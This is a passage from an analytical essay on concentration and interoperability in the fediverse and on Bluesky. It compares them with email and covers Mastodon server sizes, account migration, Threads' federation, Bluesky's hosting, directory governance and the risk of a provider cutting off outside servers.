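*Labour pains*, a study of how moderators coped with Mastodon's growth, explains that they work server by server. They can remove an account on their own server, block one outside account, or block an entire outside server. If mastodon.social blocked small.example, nobody on mastodon.social would receive Alice's posts, even if she had done nothing wrong. Mail administrators have long blocked internet addresses in the same way, and both they and fediverse administrators share blocklists. Hof (2025), in the newsletter *Fediverse Report*, describes a WordPress feature that keeps a site's blocks in sync with a shared list.

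A blocked server can sometimes find out more than Alice's mail host could. Threads publishes a list of the servers it blocks, along with an appeal form, according to *Last Week in Fediverse*. Fenollosa wanted something like this from the big mail providers. The list mistakenly included mastodon.social for a while, and the reasons given for some blocks were too vague to tell the servers what they had done wrong.

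### How users are spread across servers

On 2 August 2024 Xavier took data on 21,146 servers from a site that tracks the fediverse. About a million people were active each month, not counting Threads. Half of them used 20 servers, and 80% used 189. About 225,000 used mastodon.social. Of all the servers, 82% had fewer than five active users, and 24% had none. But Xavier found that visits to social media sites in general were more concentrated.

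In July 2026, *How social media interoperability could restore user choice* (Riederle, 2026) put Mastodon at roughly 740,000 active users on more than 8,000 servers. A month later, mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026) listed 268,954 active users for mastodon.social, or about 36% of that total. Xavier's figures imply only about 22%, but they include people who use other fediverse software, so the two shares don't establish a trend. The other Mastodon servers are clearly much smaller. In December 2025 the second-largest had 40,000 active users, according to Hof, and nearly all the rest had 10,000 or fewer.

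Mastodon.social's share of Mastodon users is slightly above Gmail's probable share of the world's email addresses, and no other server is as large relative to it as Microsoft is to Google in email. On the project's blog, Mastodon (2019), Mastodon's creator Eugen Rochko worried about "effective centralization" and cited Gmail's position in email as a warning. He had closed and reopened sign-ups on mastodon.social several times. But he also thought the network had to grow to compete, because a musician looks for the network with the most fans, whatever the sizes of its servers. Growth usually took priority, and by 2024 Mastodon was suggesting a default server to newcomers who found the choice confusing, as Schiffer reported in *How Mastodon made friends with Meta*. TechBriefly's *Mastodon reveals major plans to simplify onboarding for new users* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Mastodon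 planned to promote smaller servers during sign-up.

Kumar's argument works about as well for mastodon.social as for Gmail. If mastodon.social refused all outside posts, its users would lose contact with nearly two-thirds of active Mastodon users, while the other servers would stay connected to each other. Mastodon is more exposed to another danger Kumar lists, that dominant software replaces the standard. The organisation that runs mastodon.social also writes the software that most of the other servers use, so they would probably have to follow if it strayed from ActivityPub.

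Financial losses and burnout may concentrate the network sooner. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, summarises a survey by IFTAS, a non-profit that supports fediverse moderators, of over 400 servers that together host about a third of all known accounts. Of the servers that reported their finances, 65% lose money every month. Together these servers cost €85,000 a month and take in €37,000. On 58% of servers with more than ten accounts, volunteers do all the moderation. Over the past year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout and another 14% had experienced it. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the shortfall is large. In October 2026 a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, forced administrators to make urgent repairs, and at least one server, Bonn.social, shut down temporarily.

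Of those surveyed, 60% wanted to use shared services to defend against bots and spam. Organisations did this with email when they put Proofpoint or Mimecast in front of their own servers. Shared filtering saves volunteers a lot of work, but it would let a few services decide which posts reach many independent servers.

### Moving to another server

Mastodon users can keep their contacts more easily when they change servers than Bob can when he leaves Gmail. To move, Alice opens an account on another server, lists her old account as her own in the new account's settings, and enters the new address on the old server. The old server then notifies her followers' servers, which automatically switch her followers to the new account.

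Alice's address changes, though. Xavier found in Mastodon's documentation that posts don't move and that moving followers can depend on the software at each end, although advocates of the fediverse often say that users can take everything with them. The old server also has to be running to send notice of the move, so Alice can't move her followers after it has shut down.

| Who moves | Address | Old messages or posts | Contacts |
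|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail user | Loses it | Can copy them | Has to tell everyone |
| Email user with own domain | Keeps it | Can copy them | Needn't tell anyone |
| Mastodon user | Loses it | Leaves them behind | Followers move automatically |

To keep her Mastodon address, Alice would need a whole server under her own domain, which takes more effort than editing an MX record.

Riederle, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, used these moves to test claims about interoperability that had rested mostly on theory and on older networks such as telephones. The preprint *Does Digital Platform Interoperability Deliver on Its Expectations?* (Riederle, 2026) examines three expectations: that interoperability removes the advantage of belonging to a large provider, that it makes switching easy, and that a common standard makes all providers alike. Riederle collected millions of posts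 from thousands of servers, identified users who had switched, and analysed what they wrote about their reasons and experiences.

The first expectation was only partly met. People moved towards larger servers because they felt they were missing out by being on smaller ones. They could still talk to people they knew, but it was harder to find strangers' posts and join wider conversations. Riederle attributes this to a shortage of developers rather than a technical limit, since volunteers and a tiny paid team build most of Mastodon.

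People could switch servers, but they lost their address, their posts and their membership in the old server's community. Each server also bundles its moderation rules, legal jurisdiction and quality of service, so users had to search for one that suited them in every respect.

The worry about uniformity turned out to be wrong. Servers differed in quality, rules and governance, and some users left servers that performed badly.

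*Fediverse Migrations* (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, 2024) studied 8,745 people who had changed Mastodon servers and found that 1.69% of users had done so at least once. This could mean that most people are content where they are, or that moving is too much trouble. The study can't show how many others wanted to leave and gave up, because it covers only people who switched and wrote about it publicly. Mastodon's users had already chosen an unfamiliar network over the big platforms, so they are probably more willing to switch than most Gmail users.

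The direction of the moves matters most for Kumar's argument. Mastodon users can take their followers with them when they leave, so they can put more pressure on an operator who mistreats them than Bob can put on Google. But if people who leave small servers tend to choose bigger ones, easy switching can increase concentration.

### What Threads connected

Meta had meant to launch Threads in 2023 with ActivityPub built in, but the team couldn't get the protocol working in time, as Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in an account reported by Columbia Journalism Review. The connection came later and in pieces:

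- In March 2024, Meta's *Threads has entered the fediverse* (2024) announced that adults with public profiles could switch on sharing. People on Mastodon could then follow them and see their posts.
- In mid-2024 Threads users still couldn't follow anyone on other servers, as Xavier noted, so the main connection ran one way.
- In 2025 Threads added a separate feed for posts from other servers and a way to search for their users, which Social Media Today covered while doubting that Meta would ever commit fully.
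- By then sharing was available worldwide except in the European region, where Meta had regulatory concerns, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Threads' 'Fediverse' Functionality*.

Meta said in 2025 that Threads had interacted with over 75% of fediverse servers. That figure measures the connection's reach rather than its use, since a single follower on a server could be enough to count. Hof gives better evidence of use. In January 2025, mastodon.social had records of about 25,000 Threads accounts with sharing switched on, and only 800 Threads users followed at least one account on mastodon.social. Threads had 150 million monthly users the previous April. Even against that older figure, about one user in 6,000 was sharing and one in 190,000 was following. The true numbers must be somewhat higher, because mastodon.social doesn't have a record of every Threads account, but most contact would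 be expected on that server.

Threads' design discouraged people from sharing to the fediverse. In an interview excerpted in *What Happened With Threads and the Fediverse* (2025), Rochko told the journalist Jon Henshaw that Meta had put sharing behind a setting most people didn't know about, and that a message every 30 days asked those who had turned it on whether they wanted to continue. He blamed caution in Meta's legal department after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He also thought Meta had wanted to offer creators something Twitter didn't, and lost interest once Threads attracted plenty of users without it.

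That second explanation fits where Threads' users came from. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Heath (2025), in *What's next for Threads*, that growth still came mainly from Meta's other platforms, with Instagram and Facebook showing people Threads posts until they install the app. Mastodon's users contributed little to that growth. In the same month Hayes said that Meta was maintaining the connection but that it wouldn't "help the app break out". As quoted by thenexusofprivacy (2025), he added that it is hard to keep different products consistent on one protocol over time, which is much the same complaint Google had made about XMPP.

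In June 2026 Threads reached 500 million monthly users and was close to matching X, formerly Twitter (Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads reaches 500 million user milestone*). Meta also announced communities and a setting for adjusting one's feed. On 1 December it was still extending communities, by letting users nominate new topics for them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Threads expands communities features*).

### The fear of Meta, and Prodromou's reply

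News leaked in March 2023 that Meta was planning a service that would support ActivityPub, and many people on Mastodon feared that Meta would join the network, take it over and leave. The technology industry calls this "embrace, extend, extinguish", a phrase associated with Microsoft. A company adopts a shared protocol, adds features only its own product supports, and drops the protocol once most people depend on the product. Google Talk's withdrawal from XMPP was the usual example.

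Some administrators decided to block Meta in advance. *Anti Meta Fedi Pact* calls Meta's project "a real and serious threat to the health and longevity of fedi" and commits its signers to block any server that Meta owns. More than 700 servers have signed, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *How to block Threads on Mastodon*. That is about 3% of the servers in Xavier's data. mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server, was neither blocking nor limiting Threads in August 2026, so its users could still follow people on Threads. The administrators of sciences.social (2024), a server for social scientists, at first decided to wait and see. They blocked Threads in January 2025 over moderation rather than fear of a takeover, after Meta announced that it would end fact-checking and loosen its rules on hate speech.

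Evan Prodromou (2023), a co-author of the ActivityPub standard, argued that Gmail had not taken over email. It had 1.5 billion of the world's 4.5 billion email users, or about a third. He thought people who expected commercial networks to take over the fediverse "like Gmail took over email" were mistaken about email. If everyone you know uses Gmail, he suggested, your friends may not be typical of email users.

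When someone replied that a great deal of mail does pass through Gmail, Prodromou gave the example of three people with email, only one of whom uses Gmail. Each can write to either of the others or to both, which makes nine possible messages. Only two avoid Gmail, the ones that the two people without Gmail send just to each other. Prodromou meant this to explain why Gmail looks bigger than it is, but it also means that a provider with a third of the users handles seven of the nine messages and can set conditions for many of them.

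Several replies made this point from experience. One person argued that any server that wants to reach everyone has to follow Gmail's rules. Another said that Gmail had stopped accepting mail from his server without any diagnostic message, which affected only him and the people he wrote to. Prodromou is right about mutual reach, but these complaints are about open entry, and he is too optimistic about that.

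His figure is also out of date, since the same division now gives up to 63%, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The comparison is a weaker part of the argument. Another reply pointed out that critics of Meta usually compared it to Google Talk, not Gmail, and that an analogy isn't an argument. Google ran both services and closed only Google Talk, so the comparison depends on which one Threads resembles. Prodromou thought Mastodon had the stronger position because Meta was joining an established network. That was reasonable in March 2023, when Threads had no users.

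Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, had another reason for optimism. In Techdirt's *Protocol-Based Social Media Is Having A Moment*, he conceded that Meta might try to extinguish the protocol but thought it would be restrained by users' ability to leave a badly behaved service and keep their contacts. This is fairly accurate for moves between Mastodon servers, but someone who moved from Threads to Mastodon would depend on their former Threads contacts finding a little-used feature and a separate feed.

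### What Threads users would lose

If Meta disconnected Threads from all other servers, its users would lose few of the accounts they follow. Mastodon's 740,000 active users make up about 0.15% of the two networks combined. If everyone followed people in proportion to the size of each network, a Threads user who follows 200 accounts would follow an average of 0.3 on Mastodon, and about three in four such users would follow none. The 800 followers that Hof reports suggest that the real loss would be far smaller. If Gmail disconnected in the same way, its users would lose at least 90% of their incoming messages, according to figures that Alphabet gave the European Commission.

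Mastodon's users would lose more, but not as much as the two networks' sizes suggest. They can follow only the Threads accounts that share to the fediverse, and they could still read many of those on the web. Some of these accounts are prominent. In June 2024, the four most-followed accounts in the fediverse were all on Threads, led by Barack Obama's with 4.5 million followers.

In the worked example of the backbone model, a network with Threads' share of users nearly doubles its profit on new customers, from 0.134 to 0.25, by cutting the link. This overstates the gain, because the model assumes that Mastodon would attract as many newcomers as Threads if the link were perfect. A more useful figure is the break-even share, above which cutting the link raises profit. It was about 72% for a network facing two equal rivals that stay linked to each other. For Threads to fall to that share at its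 present size, the outside servers would need about 194 million active users, about 260 times as many as Mastodon has. The exact figure rests on invented values, but Mastodon is far short of it.

Inertia wouldn't stop Meta from disconnecting Threads from the fediverse either. Banks and shops require an email address but not a fediverse one, so no outside institution would have to change its systems. Anyone who wanted to follow both networks could open a second account for free, as AOL's users did.

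Leaving would do Meta little harm, but it would also bring little benefit, because Mastodon isn't taking many of its users and a connection that hardly anyone uses probably costs little to run. Hof thinks Meta got what it wanted from the connection, including favourable attention from regulators and a place in discussions about the protocol's future. Disconnecting would lose Meta some of that. These are inferences about why Meta has stayed, since it hasn't given such reasons, but they are consistent with it keeping the connection running without improving it.

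Rochko thinks Meta would return to the work if more companies and communities made the fediverse a bigger part of their plans. They might not need 194 million users. The model counts every contact equally, but on a network of public posts a small number of accounts get most of the attention. Many Threads users would notice losing a few hundred broadcasters, sports leagues and public agencies that posted only from their own servers.

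## Bluesky compared with email

Email was one of the models for Bluesky. In 2019 the Techdirt blogger Mike Masnick argued in his essay *Protocols, Not Platforms* that social media should work more like email. Email users can choose among competing providers, programs and spam filters, and those who leave Gmail can still write to the same people. Masnick wanted posts to travel over shared protocols too, with companies competing over the apps and filters. That December Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay when he announced that Twitter would pay a small team to develop an open standard. The project became Bluesky, which later separated from Twitter.

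Masnick recalled in September 2026 that Twitter began much like an open protocol and welcomed outside developers, until commercial pressure led the company to close it. Nobody could stop the company because it controlled the whole system. Masnick now holds Dorsey's old seat on Bluesky's board and has a stake in its attempt to build an open network.

Email falls short of Masnick's picture in one respect, because Bob loses bob@gmail.com if he leaves Gmail. Bluesky's engineers wanted users to be able to leave a provider and keep their identity, data and contacts, which they call credible exit.

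### The path of one post

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which splits up the jobs that a single Mastodon server does. Suppose Alice has an account with her hosting company and Bob has one with Bluesky.

1. When Alice signs up, her host creates a permanent identifier for her, a random-looking string, and registers it in a public directory called the Public Ledger of Credentials (PLC). The entry gives her handle, which is the name other people see, and the server that holds her data. Handles are domain names, so hers can be alice.small.example.
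2. Alice writes a post in an app, which saves it on her personal data server. This server also holds her profile, her likes and the list of people she follows.
3. A relay collects updates from data servers across the network and combines them into a single stream, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains.
4. An app service (the protocol's own term is AppView) reads the stream, keeps a copy of the posts, and works out reply threads, like counts and feeds. Independent moderation and feed services can read the same stream.
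5. Bob opens the Bluesky app, which fetches his timeline from Bluesky's app service. Alice's post is there because Bob follows her identifier.
6. Bob's reply goes to his own data server, marked as an answer to her post. Alice sees it when her app service finds it in the stream.

Alice's mail host delivers each message to the recipient's provider, but her data server only publishes her posts, and app services have to gather them. In *There Are No Instances in atproto* (2026), the programmer Dan Abramov compares this to blogs and Google Reader, an app that gathered new posts from the blogs a person followed, while the posts stayed wherever their authors hosted them. Because hosting and gathering are separate jobs, Abramov thinks it is a mistake to look for "Bluesky instances" that resemble Mastodon servers.

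This design helps small hosts. Alice would see only part of the network on a tiny Mastodon server, but on a small Bluesky host she sees as much as Bob if her app service reads the full stream. Bluesky's app service could still omit her posts, just as Gmail can refuse her mail. Bob would then need a different app service to see them, but he could switch without changing hosts.

### Moving to another host

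Suppose Bob wants to leave Bluesky's servers, where his handle is bob.bsky.social. His new host copies his posts, likes and follows. Whoever holds the key to his identity signs an update to his directory entry so that it names the new server. Other people's follow lists contain his permanent identifier, so he keeps his followers and they don't have to do anything. Alice can do much the same in email by editing her MX record, but unlike Bob, she has to own a domain.

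Bob may lose his handle, though, because Bluesky owns bsky.social, just as Google owns gmail.com. Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the ActivityPub standard, points out in *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (2024) that the company could give his old handle to someone else. His friends might also doubt that the new handle was really his. He could avoid both problems by using his own domain as his handle from the start.

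The key is a bigger obstacle, because if Bob signed up through Bluesky's app, the company holds it for him. The PLC Organization (2026), a new body that plans to take over the directory, defends this practice, saying that keys are hard for users to manage and that a host holding them can restore an account with an ordinary password reset. But a normal move then needs the old host's cooperation. If Bluesky refused to sign the update, or went out of business, Bob could move only if he had already registered a key of his own.

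Lemmer-Webber concluded that Bluesky would always control the identities of people who had signed up with it. Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, corrected this in *Reply on Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024). Users can replace all the keys to their account, and after a 72-hour recovery period the company has no further control over it. But Newbold conceded that the vast majority of accounts had no key outside their host's control. Credible exit is therefore possible for users who leave on good terms or prepare in advance, but doubtful for everyone else.

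Bob would also need a copy of his posts. According to the AT Protocol blog, in March 2026 Bluesky gave an independent developer a grant to build Hubble, a mirror of all the network's public data. If Bluesky's servers disappeared, Bob could get his posts from a mirror outside the company.

Werdmuller (2026), in *The Public Ledger of Credentials directory is taking flight*, values credible exit most as protection against monopoly, since a company has less power over users who can leave. But users need somewhere to go, and the alternatives are still small.

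### How much runs outside the company

According to the protocol's home page, it has more than 40 million users. The directory lists many more identities because it includes bots, spam and deleted accounts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) exported the whole directory and found 66.9 million. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds*, a tracker that reads the same records, counted 115.2 million on 7 September 2026, but a single spam host had registered 42.3 million of them. None of the accounts Sifa sampled from that host worked.

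Sifa also estimates how many accounts each host has now by taking the number created there, adding those that moved in and subtracting those that moved out. Bluesky has 69.5 million, a far larger share than any email provider has. The largest independent host is Blacksky, which built its service around a Black community and has about 42,000. Eurosky, a European project, has 31,500, and Tangled, a site for sharing code, has 30,800. The nine independent hosts that Sifa lists by name have about 129,000 accounts in total, or 0.19% of all non-spam accounts. That figure excludes people who run their own servers, because Sifa groups them with the spam hosts.

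| Part of the network | Outside the company | Date and method |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | About 129,000 at nine named hosts, against 69.5 million at Bluesky | 7 September 2026, Sifa's estimate from directory records |
| Data servers | About 3,200 active, possibly including some of Bluesky's | September 2026, servers that answered a probe in the previous 14 days |
| Relays | At least seven | May 2025 to January 2026, operators' own reports |
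| App services | Several, including Blacksky's | 2026, developers' reports |

Nobody seems to publish a full count of relays or app services. The seven relays are Blacksky's, three that a developer called phil was running when *ATmosphere Report* covered them in May 2025, and three that *Relay good news* (Sri, 2026) announced for North America, Europe and Asia. Some may have closed since. Sri's relays find new data servers by copying the list from Bluesky's relay every few hours. This is convenient but not necessary, since the directory also records where each account's data is.

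Few accounts have changed hosts. Sifa's table of moves, which doesn't state the period it covers, lists 21,853 accounts that left Bluesky for other hosts and 296 that went the other way. The departures amount to about 0.03% of Bluesky's accounts, a much smaller share than on Mastodon. Eurosky, whose platform includes a service for moving accounts, gained the most, with 14,717 arrivals, so nearly half of its accounts may have come from other hosts. Blacksky grew mostly through direct sign-ups.

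### Lemmer-Webber's critique

Lemmer-Webber thinks Bluesky is a good replacement for Twitter and that credible exit is worth pursuing, but she objects to calling the network decentralized or federated. She defines a decentralized system as one that spreads power so that no participant holds a special position at the center, and Bluesky clearly holds one.

She traces this to the way posts travel. Email, XMPP and ActivityPub use what she calls message passing, in which a server delivers each message to its recipient, like a letter to a house. The AT Protocol uses a "shared heap", in which everyone leaves their letters at one post office and has to search the whole pile for their own mail. A server that has only part of the pile will miss replies. Bluesky avoids this because its app service has the whole pile, but only an organisation with enough money can do the same.

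Lemmer-Webber also uses Google Reader as an example, but draws the opposite lesson from Abramov's. People once read blogs through many programs, and Google Reader became the most popular. When Google closed it, reading by feed collapsed, although the blogs were still online. Open hosting therefore didn't protect a network that had come to depend on one company to gather its posts. She adds that Bluesky's direct messages all pass through the company, wherever users keep their data.

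Newbold accepted much of this, including that direct messages were "totally centralized" and that almost everyone relied on Bluesky's servers and software. But Newbold argued that any successful public network will attract a large company that indexes all of it, as Google did with the web, so it is better to plan for that and make the index replaceable. Bluesky also wanted to match the big platforms by showing complete threads, which Newbold thought required a full copy of the network.

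They also argued over definitions. Newbold cited the internet engineer Mark Nottingham's definition, which calls a network decentralized if it doesn't always rely completely on a single point. In her answer, *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), Lemmer-Webber traced its wording to a 1964 paper by Paul Baran, whose work shaped the internet's design. Baran had used it for hierarchical networks that he considered too centralized. Newbold did agree that "federation" wasn't the best word for Bluesky.

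Their disagreement about email matters more. Nottingham wants standards to help users switch providers, which is close to credible exit. Lemmer-Webber answers that standards should also help people become providers, and she cites the difficulty of self-hosting email as a warning. Credible exit protects a network's users, and it can succeed even if almost no newcomers can afford to run one of the network's main services.

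### What a full copy costs

Lemmer-Webber backed her argument with a calculation. Suppose 26 people each run their own complete server and send one message a day to one other person. With message passing, the network carries 26 messages a day. With a shared heap, every server has to receive every message, so the network carries 26 × 26 = 676. Five more people would add five messages a day with message passing and 285 with a shared heap. If a million people ran their own servers on a shared heap, five more would add about ten million messages a day.

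The arithmetic is correct for a network in which everyone keeps a full copy. But most people will share a host, as they do with email, and if 20 organisations each ran a complete app service, the total work would be 20 times that of one. A handful of such services could probably keep exit credible. The calculation does show the work a newcomer faces, because a new app service has to process everyone's posts to serve its first customer, whereas a new mail host handles only its own customers' mail.

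Her cost figures are out of date. She reported that a relay needed one terabyte of storage in July 2024 and five that November. From a quick search of one hosting company's prices, she estimated a cost of about $55,000 a year. Newbold found cheaper storage at the same company for $512 a month, and a dedicated server would have cost about $566 a month at the prices she listed. She guessed that a relay would need ten terabytes within a month, but Newbold put the requirement at about 16 in a reply.

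In spring 2025 Bluesky's engineers changed the protocol so that relays no longer had to store the network's whole history. In *A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month* (2025), Newbold described running one on a rented server with 160 gigabytes of disk. Abramov put the cost at about $30 a month in June 2026. The lowest figures assume that the relay keeps only a short stretch of recent posts for services that need to catch up. Newbold's relay kept two hours of posts, which took 21 gigabytes. Blacksky's operator, quoted in the forum thread *This is what solidarity looks*, needed about 200 gigabytes for each day of posts, so the usual 72 hours would take about 600 gigabytes, far more than Newbold's server had. Even so, *ATmosphere Report* put the cost of a relay at under $50 a month.

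Lemmer-Webber's 2024 estimate left out app services, which still have to store the posts. In an online discussion, an operator who runs a data server, a relay and an app service reported spending about $1,772 a month in total, mostly on the app service and its 16-terabyte database. This comes to about $21,000 a year, less than half of Lemmer-Webber's first estimate for the relay alone. A service with 40,000 accounts could cover it with about 4 cents a month from each, but one with 400 accounts would need $4.43 from each. The total cost is too high for hobbyists but manageable for a club or a small company.

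The software is a harder problem. Koch (2026), in *Open Sourcing our Bluesky Dataplane*, explains that Bluesky publishes most of its code but not the database layer that its app service runs on. The published version can't handle the full network, so each alternative project has to rebuild that layer. One developer spent just over a month loading the network's past posts, then found that keeping up with new ones was most of the work because the published indexing code was too slow (*in and out, quick appview adventure*). Koch releases a replacement, but only as a proof of concept. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about services for astronomers, predicts that if the company turned hostile, users could move their data and carry on in a clone of the app. Before they could do that, somebody would have to build the clone's database.

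Running only one part of Bluesky can be cheap. A popular feed called For You runs from its developer's living room for $30 a month, including electricity, according to Willison (2026). It keeps 90 days of relevant data, and the developer thinks it could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users if they switched to its cheapest algorithm.

### Who controls the directory and the standard

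Every move between hosts depends on the directory, which Bluesky still runs. The company announced in September 2025 that it would help set up an independent operator, and the PLC Organization, a Swiss association, was set up in early 2026. By 28 September it had a statute, a bank account and a board of five, but it had not yet taken over the directory or written the policies for running it. Its money so far has come from Bluesky. Newbold sits on the board, and another member, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, holds a tiny investment in the company. Newbold is also on the board of a second community body, the Atmosphere Community Cooperative, so both bodies still have ties to Bluesky.

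The directory's operator can't forge an update, because each needs a signature from a key that the account's owner or host holds. But it could refuse an update, which would stop the owner from moving the account. Since February 2026 anyone has been able to run a copy of the directory. Copies can't accept updates, but they would let apps keep finding accounts if the original went down. Email relies on the domain name system in a similar way, and Lemmer-Webber remarks that if an organisation like ICANN takes over the directory, Bluesky's users will have to trust both it and ICANN.

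Work on the standard is further along. Bluesky's engineers submitted two drafts to the IETF in September 2025, and a working group began in April 2026. The IETF agenda for the group's 18 November meeting included the format of a user's data and the form of addresses for individual posts, both to be presented by Bluesky engineers, but not the directory or app services. An IETF standard would stop Bluesky from changing the data format and post addresses on its own, though its servers could still stop following the standard. Bluesky has owned the trademark on the protocol's name since July 2026 and says it holds the trademark to protect other projects that use the name.

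### If Bluesky disconnected

Email had many providers before any of them grew large, so Gmail's first users already had contacts who used other providers. Bluesky, by contrast, built the first app and attracted several million people before it let outside data servers connect in early 2024, so nearly everyone its users follow was on the company's servers from the start.

One way Bluesky could cut others off is to drop outside accounts from its app. If people followed accounts at random, someone who follows 200 would lose about 0.4 accounts on average, and seven in ten such users would lose none. That is close to the figure for Threads and Mastodon. Outsiders could still read Bluesky's posts through their own relays.

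The other way is for Bluesky to stop relays from reading its data servers. Outsiders would then lose almost the entire network, but Bluesky's users would also lose custom feeds from services such as For You, which need the public stream to build them. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) found 97,719 custom feeds. These feeds are the closest thing Bluesky has to the receipts and password resets that Gmail users get from outside. But the company could copy the popular feeds or give selected developers private access, whereas Google can't replace the banks that email its users.

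Bluesky may come under pressure to try. *Atmosphere の経済* (Nighthaven, 2026), a Japanese essay on the network's finances, reports that the company has raised $123 million from investors and so far sold little besides domain names and T-shirts. Its new chief executive, Toni Schneider, said in August that it would start making money this year. The network's open design limits how it can do that. Anyone can read a public post without Bluesky's app, so the company can't charge for access, and if it showed advertisements, users could switch to an app without them. Lemmer-Webber expects investors in that position to push the company to close public access, much as Twitter did.

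Cutting off outside hosts would hurt the company more if more activity took place on them. A reasonable guess is that the loss would start to matter when outside hosts supplied about 5% of what people read, because someone who follows 200 accounts would then lose about ten. At Bluesky's present size, 5% of accounts would be about 3.7 million, or 28 times as many as the named hosts have. In the backbone model's worked example, a cut-off would stop being profitable only when outside hosts had about 28% of users, or 27 million accounts. The models would rule out a profitable cut-off altogether only if outside hosts had half of all users.

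Nobody knows exactly how much of Bluesky's activity comes from accounts on outside hosts, partly because the number of accounts is a poor measure of activity. If the 129,000 outside accounts are as active as the average, they supply about 0.2% of the posts. If all of them were used every day, they would make up about an eighth of the million daily users. The true share is probably much closer to 0.2%, but a few popular outside accounts could matter more than thousands of quiet ones.

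Researchers could narrow this down for Bluesky, though not for email, because Bluesky's stream is public and shows which account each post and like comes from. But a count of posts wouldn't show how many Bluesky users would leave if the outside accounts vanished, and that also depends on whether another app was ready for them to use.
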